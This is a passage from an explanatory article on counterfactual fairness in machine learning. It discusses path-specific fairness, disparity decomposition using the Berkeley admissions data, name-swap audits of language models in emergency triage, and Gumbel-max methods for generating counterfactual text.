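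Whether parity and group order are compatible depends on whether the predictor can use $A$. Listing 2 achieves both because it uses $A$. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) derives the most accurate predictor with demographic parity when $A$ is available. Like the adjustment of Generali Lince and colleagues, this predictor averages predictions across groups at the same rank, so with two equal groups the candidate with 100 would receive $(100 + 70)/2 = 85$. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) proves that a predictor that cannot use $A$ can satisfy parity and preserve the order of the best unconstrained predictions only if those predictions already satisfied parity.

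### Different causes of bias, different group criteria

Anthis and Veitch connect group statistics to counterfactual fairness more carefully, by asking how the protected attribute came to be associated with the outcome in the data. They show that this determines which group criterion a counterfactually fair predictor meets. Besides demographic parity, they consider two common criteria. Equalized odds requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups among people with the same outcome. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the outcome equally often in every group.

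| Source of the association | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record more of the crimes that one group commits | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Sick patients and rich patients are more likely to have a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | A bank has data only on its customers, who differ in finances and group | Calibration |

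An example with invented numbers shows why parity is the wrong check for the lab tests. A rich district and a poor one each have 100 sick and 100 healthy residents. In each district, 80 of the sick and 20 of the healthy have a blood marker that does not depend on the district, and a classifier flags everyone tested who has it. In the rich district everyone is tested, so the classifier flags 100 of 200, or 50%. In the poor district all the sick are tested but only half the healthy, 10 of whom have the marker, so the classifier flags 90 of 150, or 60%. The rates differ even though moving a patient to the other district would not change the marker. Equalized odds holds, because the classifier flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy who are tested in both districts.

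Anthis and Veitch checked their results on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute. They introduced one kind of bias at a time and trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each version of the data. The table gives the difference between the groups on each criterion. In every row, the difference is closest to zero for the criterion their results predict.

| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
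|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

The fair predictor could also be more accurate than an ordinary one on unbiased data. With measurement error, it was right 77.0% of the time on the biased data, against 82.8% for the ordinary predictor. On the unbiased data, the fair predictor was right 82.0% of the time, against 80.3% for the ordinary one.

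These equivalences require that nothing in the model influences the protected attribute, and that the features $A$ affects carry no further information about the outcome once $A$ and the unaffected features are known. They also require faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects never cancel exactly. A designer can rely on the implication from counterfactual fairness to the matching criterion without worrying much about cancellation. The reverse implication is more fragile, but Anthis and Veitch suggest that designers use it by enforcing the matching group criterion with existing tools to achieve counterfactual fairness. Adjusting a classifier until the rates match can produce the very cancellation that faithfulness rules out. The college that would reverse its decisions under $1 - s$ also violates faithfulness, since group membership changes every applicant's score but the distribution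 of scores is the same for each group.

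## Must every effect of the protected attribute count as unfair?

The basic test recomputes every descendant of $A$, so a classifier can fail because of any effect the protected attribute has on its output. The usual argument against being so strict comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted 44% of the men but only 35% of the women. The picture changes when one looks at separate majors, here six of them:

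| Major | Share of the men who applied to it | Men admitted | Share of the women who applied to it | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 62% | 6% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 63% | 1% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 37% | 32% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 33% | 20% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 28% | 21% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 6% | 19% | 7% |

Women did better than men in four of the six. But more than half of the men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, and only 7% of the women did. Over all six majors, the university admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. If both sexes had applied to the majors in the same proportions, the rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*

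At the university, applicants' sex affected which department they chose, and the department affected their chance of admission. A classifier that looked only at the department would fail the basic test, because some women would have applied to a different department if they had been men. Kusner and colleagues find the women's higher rejection rate acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicants' control. They would still object if the university treated men and women differently within a department.

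### Keeping the permitted features

In the supplement to their paper, they modify the criterion to allow for this. The modeller lists the paths from $A$ to the outcome that count as unfair. Let $X_c$ stand for the features that lie on none of these paths, and $x_c$ for their values on the person's record. Definition 7 calls a predictor path-dependently counterfactually fair if, for every record, every output $y$ and every other group $a'$,

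$$P_{x,a}(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a,\; X_c \leftarrow x_c} = y) = P_{x,a}(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a',\; X_c \leftarrow x_c} = y)$$

The three steps become:

1. Abduction infers the background variables from the whole record, as before.
2. Action sets $A$ to $a'$ and also fixes each permitted feature at its actual value.
3. Prediction recomputes the other descendants of $A$ and runs the classifier.

If every path from $A$ counts as unfair, the path-specific test is the same as the basic counterfactual fairness test, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes for path-specific fairness in general. If every feature is permitted, the test only flips the $A$ column and leaves the other features unchanged.

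Here is an invented case with one permitted feature and one forbidden one. Let $A$ be 1 for women, $D$ the competitiveness of the department an applicant chooses, and $R$ the rating in her reference:

$$D = 2A + U_D, \qquad R = U_R - 3A$$

Women apply to more competitive departments, and referees mark them down by 3 points. The modeller permits only the first effect. One woman has department $D = 5$ and reference $R = 6$, so $U_D = 3$ and $U_R = 9$. As a man, she would have had $D = 3$ and $R = 9$. The path-specific test changes her reference to 9 but leaves her department at 5.

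| Score | As recorded ($A=1$, $D=5$, $R=6$) | Basic test ($A=0$, $D=3$, $R=9$) | Path-specific test ($A=0$, $D=5$, $R=9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R - D$ | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| $R + 3A - D$ | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| $R + 5A - D$ | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The first score fails both tests. The second gives women back the 3 points that referees took off, so it passes the path-specific test, but it fails the basic one because it still penalises the applicant for her choice of department. The third also compensates women for choosing competitive departments, as the basic test requires, but it fails the path-specific test because the extra 2 points count as a direct advantage for women. A classifier can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

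The last result depends on how one describes the score. On a real record, $R + 5A - D$ always equals $U_R - U_D$, and a predictor defined directly from these background variables passes Definition 7 because changing $A$ does not affect them. The two descriptions always agree in the basic test, but they disagree here because a man with $D = 5$ and $R = 9$ would have a different $U_D$ from hers. An auditor who can only run the finished classifier on altered records will report a failure.

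### Correcting only the unfair part of a feature

Definition 7 either keeps a feature or recomputes all of it, which is awkward if the feature is on both kinds of path. Suppose a good reference encourages people to try for more competitive departments:

$$D = 2A + \tfrac{1}{3}R + U_D$$

For the same applicant, $U_D$ is now $5 - 2 - 2 = 1$. Sex affects the reference, which affects the department, so the department now lies on an unfair path. Recomputing the department under Definition 7 gives $0 + 3 + 1 = 4$. This also removes the direct effect of sex on department choice, which the modeller meant to permit.

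*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) avoids this by changing the protected attribute only along the arrows that create the unfairness. The equation for the reference uses $A = 0$ and gives 9. The equation for the department keeps $A = 1$ but uses the corrected reference, so $D = 2 + 3 + 1 = 6$. The applicant keeps her own preferences and gains the encouragement a fair reference would have given her.

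Chiappa trains the model on unmodified data and corrects each record when making a prediction. In a linear model, this gives the ordinary prediction minus the effect of $A$ along the unfair paths. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes the same subtraction as the simplest path-specific predictor. By contrast, the method in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* limits the unfair effect during training and then averages over the features which that effect reaches, so it discards the information those features carry about the individual.

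The correction works only if abduction recovers background variables that don't depend on $A$. If the fitted equation for a feature is wrong, the part it misses ends up in the estimated background variable, which can then differ systematically between men and women. Chiappa therefore infers the background variables with a neural network and penalizes it during training if their distributions differ between men and women.

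Chiappa's main experiment used the Adult census data, with 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. It counted the direct effect of sex and every path through marital status as unfair. Sex could still affect the prediction through education, or through occupation and working hours, as long as the path did not go through marital status.

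| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 82.7% |
| Chiappa's correction, no penalty | 81.2% |
| Chiappa's correction, medium penalty | about 78% |
| Chiappa's correction, largest penalty | 73.4% |
| *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, limit too loose to matter | 73.8% |
| *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, strict limit | 73.4% |

Chiappa regards 78% as the accuracy of a fair predictor because, at that penalty, the distributions of the inferred variables for men and women looked similar in plots. The experiment did not separately measure how much unfairness remained. The comparison with the older method is more convincing. That method's accuracy was almost as low when the limit on unfairness had no effect, so most of the loss came from averaging away individual information. An earlier version of the paper, Chiappa and Gillam's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), describes 74% as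 the accuracy of a dummy classifier on these data. By that standard, the older method and Chiappa's method with the largest penalty had both learned almost nothing useful.

The earlier version also includes a test on the Berkeley records. Chiappa and Gillam altered the data to favour men and disadvantage women directly, then tried to remove this direct effect while keeping the effect of department. Using both sex and department, they predicted 71.6% of decisions correctly. Using only the effect of department, they predicted 67.9%, the target for a fair predictor. Their method reached 67.1%.

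### Dividing a disparity into three parts

The switch rate shows how often a change of group changes the decision, but not by which path. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) raises this problem for banks that screen customers. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) illustrate it for group statistics with two invented universities. Men are 14 percentage points more likely to get in at both, but only the second discriminates directly, because the first considers only the department and the second considers only the applicant's sex.

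They divide such a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Let $w$ stand for women and $m$ for men, and let $Y_{m,D_w}$ be the decision if the university treated an applicant as a man but the applicant chose a department as a woman. With $P(\cdot)$ as the probability of admission, the gap is

$$\underbrace{P(Y_{m,D_w} \mid w) - P(Y_w \mid w)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{P(Y_m \mid w) - P(Y_{m,D_w} \mid w)}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{P(Y_m \mid m) - P(Y_m \mid w)}_{\text{spurious}}$$

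The calculation starts with the women's actual admission rate. The direct part is how much that rate would change if the university treated them as men, and the indirect part is how much further it would change if they also chose departments as men. Any remaining difference between them and the actual men is spurious, which means it comes from characteristics associated with sex but not caused by it. For example, at the bank that lent only to people over 40, the whole 20-point gap between locals and immigrants was spurious. Counterfactual fairness does not take spurious differences into account.

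We can apply the division to the six Berkeley majors if we assume that there is no spurious part and that no hidden factor affects both the choice of major and the decision. The table combines each sex's choice of majors with each sex's admission rates:

| | Women's admission rates | Men's admission rates |
|---|---|---|
| Women's choice of majors | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Men's choice of majors | 51.5% | 44.5% |

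If we start from women's overall admission rate of 30.3% and first substitute men's admission rates within each major, the overall rate doesn't change. Substituting men's choice of majors then adds 14.2 points, so on this calculation the whole gap is indirect. If we substitute the majors first, the indirect part is 21.2 points and the direct part is −7.0, a disadvantage for men. The order matters because women's largest advantage was in major A, where many men but few women applied.

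The direct effect of zero also averages out differences between majors. Women gained from their higher admission rates in A, B, D and F, and lost about as much in C and E. Plečko and Bareinboim give a starker example, a start-up that favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 points each way. The average direct effect of sex is zero, although the start-up uses sex in every decision.

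Mahajan (2025), in *CausalFairnessInAction*, averages the two orders, which for Berkeley would give −3.5 points direct and 17.7 indirect. With classifiers trained on standard data sets, Mahajan reports:

| Data | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 20.3 points | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| COMPAS, race | 32.6 points | 15.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |

These figures need some caution, because the same software gives inconsistent results on law school data. It attributes a gap of 0.98 grade points entirely to direct and indirect effects of race, but when it changes individuals' race, it finds a difference of only 0.001 and reports that the model is counterfactually fair. If no part of the gap is spurious, the individual differences should average about the whole gap, so the two calculations can't both be right under one causal model. Mahajan instead takes the results to show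 that groups and individuals can give different answers.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, divide gaps in error rates in the same way. In their example, race always coincides with prior convictions and with a demographic feature, so three classifiers that each use a different one of these three features have identical error rates. Using race would count as direct discrimination, using prior convictions as indirect, and using the demographic feature as spurious.

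### When data cannot separate the paths

The Berkeley calculation fails if a hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the decision. Suppose half of all applicants went to a well-connected school, but the records don't show which ones. All the men apply to a large department, and so do the women from that school. The university admits everyone who applies to that department and nobody else.

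Two admission rules fit these records perfectly. The committee might look only at the department, or it might ignore the department and admit anyone who is a man or went to the school. Either way, all the men and half of the women get in. The 50-point gap is entirely indirect under the first rule and entirely direct under the second. More records of the same kind would not show which rule the committee uses, but an experiment that moved applications between departments would.

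Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, data determine the average direct, indirect and spurious effects for each group. In general, data don't determine the effects for one individual, or for people with a particular value of a mediator (a feature, such as department, through which the protected attribute acts). Determining those effects would again require knowing the cross-world correlation. Permitting a feature helps here, because an auditor using Definition 7 can read its value from the record instead of guessing its counterfactual value.

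Another difficulty arises if a feature has both fair and unfair consequences. Suppose a college accepts that references influence the choice of department but doesn't want their bias to affect its decision directly. The model must then use two references for the same woman, the actual one when she chooses a department and the corrected one when the college decides. Nobody has both, so even an average effect may depend on untestable assumptions. *PC-Fairness* gives bounds on path-specific effects, which are useful in such cases.

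### Is the choice of department free?

All these methods need someone to decide which paths are fair. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) say in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* that this takes careful ethical and sociological thought, and that a data set alone may not be enough to decide it.

Kusner and colleagues defend the choice of department by arguing that free will overrides any cultural conditions behind the difference. A more modest defence is that the university isn't responsible for those conditions. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that society may be to blame for giving women the wrong incentives, but the university may not be discriminating. Also, a woman who applied to major F might have applied to major A as a man, but the staff who select students for F can't offer her a place in A.

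Chiappa and Isaac reply that women may avoid a department because of open or covert discouragement, in which case accepting their choices means accepting the results of discrimination. The university may also be responsible for the other half of the path, from department to admission. If it lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer, women's free choice of those departments would not excuse it.

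The appeal to free will also seems to justify too much. Ada chose her red car at least as freely as a student chooses a department, yet Kusner and colleagues treat the surcharge as unfair. Relevance is a better reason for treating the two cases differently. The colour of a car has no effect on accidents, whereas a department with few places has to turn most people away, whoever they are. American law has a similar idea, business necessity, which can justify a practice that disadvantages one group if it serves a genuine need of the business. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) applies this idea to the three parts of a disparity, requiring any part that business necessity doesn't cover to be zero.

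A variable's relevance to the prediction doesn't always make the path through it fair. Prior arrests help to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, but Chiappa and Isaac point out that they also reflect where police patrol. The path through them may therefore be only partly fair.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions choose which paths are admissible. But an institution that chooses for itself has an incentive to permit too much, and if it permits every mediator, it can pass just by deleting $A$. One safeguard is to publish the result both with and without each disputed feature permitted. For the applicant with the biased reference, the score $R + 3A - D$ doesn't change if her choice of department is permitted and changes by 2 points if it isn't, so critics can see how much depends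 on that judgement.

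## Can the three steps be run on text and images?

Auditors can run the three steps on text and images, but they need a trained neural network in place of hand-written equations. Ada's record had two numbers, and subtracting $2A$ from the redness of her car gave $U$, her background variable. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, and nobody can write down how a person's sex affects each of them. Sentences are no easier, because their words depend on one another and a writer can express the same thought in many ways. Without equations, auditors have no obvious $U$ to infer.

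Most audits of text therefore skip abduction. The auditor swaps names, pronouns or identity words, leaves everything else alone and runs the classifier again.

### Swapping identity words

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) applied an early version of this test to classifiers that detect toxic comments. One such classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The word "gay" appears relatively often in the toxic comments used to train these classifiers. The researchers' test swaps one identity word for another, which changes whom a comment mentions but not who wrote it. They called a classifier fair if the swap never changes its score by more than a set limit.

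On short non-toxic comments, swapping identity words changed the score by 14 percentage points on average. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder reduced this to zero, because it made the original and swapped comments identical. Adding swapped comments to the training data reduced it only to 12.7 points. Penalizing differences between the scores of original and swapped comments reduced it to 0.2 points, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But for identity words that were not in the training list, the same penalty reduced the average change only from 9.1 points to 7.6.

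Equal scores are not always right, either. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. With the strongest penalty, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, and caught 20 that it had missed. For 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that swapping the identity term should have changed the score. The penalty also had mixed effects on equalized odds. The average gap between identity groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 8.2 to 11.2 points, while the gap in the share of non-toxic comments correctly passed fell from 8.4 to 4.1.

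### What a swap leaves unchanged

Suppose a hospital's classifier receives a note saying that Rosa, a 52-year-old woman, has chest pain and takes a sedative. Swapping the name and gender produces a note about Robert, a 52-year-old man with chest pain who takes a sedative. Doctors attribute women's pain to psychological causes more often than men's, according to research cited in *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026). If that is why Rosa has a sedative, she might have had a heart drug as a man. The three steps would recompute the medication, and the classifier might then treat the case as more urgent. The swap keeps the sedative, so it is the textual equivalent of flipping the $A$ column in a table. *Belief-Sim* (2026) similarly warns that a language model whose answer rarely changes after a swap can still be unfair, because demographic effects may reach the answer indirectly.

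Larger edits don't necessarily solve this. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compares deleting identity words, substituting them, and having a language model rewrite the text. Deletion often leaves broken sentences. A good rewrite must be fluent and keep roughly the original meaning, so it couldn't give Rosa a different drug.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 language models that grade call-centre staff, using 3,000 real transcripts. For ethnicity, they changed either the employee's name alone or both the name and the employee's language, such as by adding a few Spanish words. Across 13 kinds of change, including some unrelated to identity, the models reversed 5.4% to 13.0% of their yes-or-no judgements. The added phrases came from a prepared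 list, whereas abduction would have used the transcript to infer how that particular employee would have spoken. The researchers therefore describe their standard as consistency, not a causal property.

### An audit of emergency triage

Young and Matthews used swaps to audit five language models on emergency triage, the ranking of patients by how soon they need care. They wrote short case descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital, with invented first names. For 9,346 patients, they wrote a second version that changed the gender and name but kept the complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The models assigned each version a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. With four wordings of the request, this produced 374,275 answers.

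The table gives the results for the standard wording, except in the third column, where the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the male version did. The last column is the difference between women and men in the share assigned to level 1 or 2.

| Language model | Level changed after swap | Level changed with details removed | Female-to-male ratio | Group difference |
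|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.4 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.2 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.7 points |

The group differences are small even though many individual patients change level. Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute anything below 5% to chance, and all five language models exceeded that. But the third column suggests that 5% was too low for most of them. With the details removed, the two versions of a patient should be the same text, so any remaining changes are noise. Noise is rare for Gemini, so nearly all of its 11.7% must come from the swap. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often, or more often, when there was nothing to swap. The comparison is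 imperfect because a shorter description may produce a different amount of noise. The researchers measured noise directly only for Gemini, by repeating identical requests, and found 0.4%.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should affect both sexes equally. DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman about twice as often as to the man. The cause differed between language models. Changing only the gender and keeping the name gave a ratio of 1.00 for Gemini but still 1.57 for DeepSeek.

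Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why the rate of change is such a poor guide. For a yes-or-no decision, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of a yes for the two versions of a patient. The probability that the two answers differ is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac12\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is how often the answer changes when the same version is run twice, averaged over the two versions. Only the second term comes from the swap, and squaring makes it small. If a patient has a 60% chance of admission when described as a man and a 50% chance when described as a woman, the answers differ 50% of the time, but noise alone accounts for 49 of those 50 percentage points. A serious disadvantage of 10 points therefore adds only one point to the rate.

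The researchers ran one language model ten times on each of 16 invented cases and found that 8.7% of pairs of identical runs gave different answers. Across six language models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They recommend measuring the rate for every system under audit and testing whether changes favour one group. They also say that swapping a description tests whether an answer depends on those words, but does not test a causal counterfactual.

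Their argument also weakens a more reassuring result. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 language models on decisions such as hiring, lending and sentencing. Changing names and other demographic details reversed 2.2% of decisions on average, less than the 5% or so that changed after trivial edits to punctuation or wording. They infer that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. But demographic changes can consistently disadvantage one group even if they reverse fewer decisions than trivial edits do, and each model was tested on only about 100 demographic swaps.

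### Regenerating a photograph

Researchers have made more progress with full counterfactuals for images. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) keeps Pearl's framework but uses neural networks to learn the equations. The modeller still has to supply the causal graph, and the method assumes no hidden common causes.

The two main ways to carry out abduction use a normalising flow or an encoder. A normalising flow is a network in which every operation can be reversed. Running it forwards turns noise and attributes into an image, and running it backwards recovers the noise exactly. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, notes that several researchers stress that reversibility is important for counterfactuals. But flows need a lot of computing power for large images.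 An encoder is a second network that estimates a short list of numbers, $z$, describing the image's overall structure. It gives a distribution over $z$, so the counterfactual is probabilistic and the auditor can draw several versions of the image.

In the simplest version, a network predicts the brightness of each pixel as $m(z, a)$, where $a$ is the attribute. The counterfactual brightness is

$$x' = x + m(z, a') - m(z, a)$$

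Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.62 and the network predicts 0.55. Abduction gives a remainder of 0.07. If the prediction falls to 0.40 when the attribute changes, the new brightness is $0.40 + 0.07 = 0.47$. This is the additive-error model again, with a neural network for $g$. Keeping the remainder preserves fine detail that the predictions alone often blur. If the attribute also affects other variables in the graph, the modeller recomputes them before regenerating the image.

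Pawlowski and colleagues tried the method on brain scans and on handwritten digits, with stroke thickness and brightness as the digits' attributes. Digits are useful for testing because a researcher can create them with known equations and compare the network's counterfactual with the true one.

An auditor can check counterfactual photographs of people only indirectly. Setting the attribute to its actual value should return the original photograph, but the formula above guarantees this even if the encoder is useless, because the two predictions cancel. A stricter check is to change the attribute, infer $z$ again from the new image, change the attribute back and see whether the original photograph returns. The auditor can also test whether a separate classifier recognises the new attribute, and whether features that should stay the same did. An image could pass all these checks without showing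 what the person would have looked like.

The causal graph matters as much as the quality of the image, and the image network cannot be used to determine which graph is right. In the study of blond-hair classifiers described earlier, the researchers did not count hair length as an effect of sex. If they had, the hair in the counterfactual photographs would have been a different length, and a classifier that relied on hair length would have had a higher switch rate.

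### Regenerating a text with the same noise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. To run the three steps, we need to separate the scores from the randomness. Two papers did this independently in 2024: *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, by Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues.

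Both use a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the method draws a random number $v$ between 0 and 1, computes the noise $g = -\ln(-\ln v)$, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then chooses the token with the largest total. Each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. Once the noise is fixed, the choice is deterministic, so the noise can serve as $U$.

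Take an invented language model that knows two occupations. After "She works as a", it gives "nurse" a probability of 0.6 and "doctor" 0.4. After "He works as a", the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The actual text says "She works as a nurse". Suppose the noise was 1.0 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "doctor":

| Token | Noise | Total after "She" | Total after "He" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1.0 | $\ln 0.6 + 1.0 = 0.49$ | $\ln 0.3 + 1.0 = -0.20$ |
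| doctor | 0.4 | $\ln 0.4 + 0.4 = -0.52$ | $\ln 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.04$ |

With the same noise, the counterfactual text is "He works as a doctor". The language model would then compute new scores for the next token from the changed text and reuse the noise from that position in the original.

If we have only the text, we don't know the noise. After "She", the model picks "nurse" whenever the noise for "nurse" exceeds the noise for "doctor" by more than $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, which happens 60% of the time. After "He", the difference must be more than $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, which happens 30% of the time. Any noise that gives "nurse" after "He" also gives "nurse" after "She". So, given that the original text says "nurse", the counterfactual says "nurse" with probability $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and "doctor" with probability 0.5. Running the language model again on "He works as a" with new noise would give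 "doctor" 70% of the time.

If the original had contained "doctor", the counterfactual would certainly contain it too, because that token becomes more likely. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability, meaning that another token can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen relative to the observed token's.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes two ways to infer the noise. The simpler way is to draw noise repeatedly and discard every draw that would not have produced the observed token. The faster way is to draw the observed token's total first, then draw the other tokens' totals from the values below it. Ravfogel and colleagues extend this method to whole texts. Chatzi and colleagues avoid having to infer the noise by saving the state of the random number generator when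 the language model writes the original text, which makes the counterfactual deterministic.

### What regeneration reveals about a language model

Chatzi and colleagues had two small language models generate fictional census records, listing attributes such as sex, marital status, occupation and income in a fixed order. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated part of the record in two ways. In the first, they kept everything between sex and income and regenerated only the income, which is like a swap. In the second, they regenerated every attribute after sex using the original noise, so a person's occupation could change too.

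The experiment with the language model Llama 3 8B-Instruct had 114 usable records. Under both methods, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. The changes varied more when the other attributes could adjust. The men and women in the original records had identical median incomes, so comparing those medians would not have revealed these changes.

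These results describe society as the language model represents it, not society itself. They also rest on the assumption that an attribute can affect only what is written after it. Education came after income in these records, so it could not affect anyone's income, although in reality it does.

The noise model raises another problem of non-identifiability. A different sampler could use one random number $v$ and write "nurse" after "She" if $v$ is below 0.6, but after "He" only if $v$ is above 0.7. It gives the same probabilities for each prompt as the Gumbel version, but changing "She" to "He" now turns every "nurse" into "doctor". Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its place in an established theory of how people choose. The assumption is true of a program that actually samples with Gumbel noise, as that of Chatzi and colleagues does, but it is much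 harder to defend for text by a human writer.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless applies the method to human writing, to show students how their essays could have earned a better mark. It infers the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's essay, changes the target mark in the prompt, and regenerates the essay using that noise multiplied by an adjustable number, $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new essay closer to the original. This is sensible for teaching, but an auditor who adjusted $\beta$ would be choosing how much of a person's writing depends on the protected attribute, which is what the audit is meant to measure.

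An auditor could test a separate classifier, such as one that screens job applications, by regenerating each application with another sex in the prompt and comparing the scores. The result would depend on the language model's stereotypes. If the language model changes nurses to doctors too often when it changes the sex, the classifier may look unfair for responding to a change of occupation that would not really have happened.

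### When the same words mean something else

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that reusing noise token by token preserves the token rather than its meaning. Seeing a token always makes it more likely in the counterfactual, even if it means something different there. This is why "nurse" rose from 30% to 50% above. They imagine a text adventure in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The token method makes the player more likely to pick option 2 again, which is reckless, even though the first choice was cautious.

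Longer texts can drift in a similar way. In one of the paper's examples, a language model writes a short biography of a male reporter. After the model is adjusted to make its biographies more like those of women, the token method produces a biography of a woman with a law degree, and a classifier labels her an attorney.

Their alternative applies the three steps to the meaning of an action instead of its tokens:

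1. Give the observed action a label, such as "cautious", and infer the noise behind the label.
2. Use that noise to infer the label in the changed situation.
3. Choose among the actions that fit the new label, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose that in the lion scene the language model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the inferred label is "cautious", option 1 gets $0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60\%$ and option 3 gets 40%. The method needs many samples from the language model but no access to its internal scores. Someone also has to choose the labels or have another language model propose them.

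In a test on 250 biographies, the most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with the new method and in 40% with the token method. When another language model chose the categories, the figures were 12% and 38%. The comparison is biased towards the new method because it measures success with the same labels that the method tries to preserve.

If sex affects which professions people enter, the basic test should recompute profession, so a counterfactual biography that keeps the original profession is incomplete. An auditor who labels biographies by profession may therefore be running something close to a path-specific test in which profession is a permitted feature. Labelling them by skill or seniority would let the profession change, and could give a different verdict on the same classifier.

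## Does it make sense to change a person's race or sex in a model?

In Joe's case, the action step set his homework to 2, and it is easy to picture Joe doing more homework. We can set Ada's race to 0 just as easily, but it is less clear what event this describes. It could mean that she had different parents, that a car dealer took her for a member of the other group, or that a clerk ticked another box. Some critics think we can't use this step to judge whether a decision was fair, however we interpret it. The objections below are specific to attributes such as race and sex, whereas Dawid's objection that no experiment can show how two worlds are linked applies even to a drug trial.

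### Could race be a treatment in an experiment?

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that causes must be "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments", as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, quote him. Holland and Donald Rubin shortened this to the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Applied to counterfactual fairness, the argument runs:

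1. Something is a cause only if an experimenter could, in principle, give the same person one value of it or another.
2. No experimenter could give a person a different race, or a different sex from birth.
3. Race and sex are therefore not causes.
4. A test that sets race to another value and recomputes its effects has no subject matter.

Pearl and several philosophers reject the first premise. They hold that what people can manipulate is a fact about people and has no bearing on what causes what. For example, the Moon causes the tides although nobody can move it. A defender of Holland can answer that moving the Moon is possible in principle, but that a person of another race would not be the same person. The dispute is then about what counts as possible in principle, which the slogan doesn't specify.

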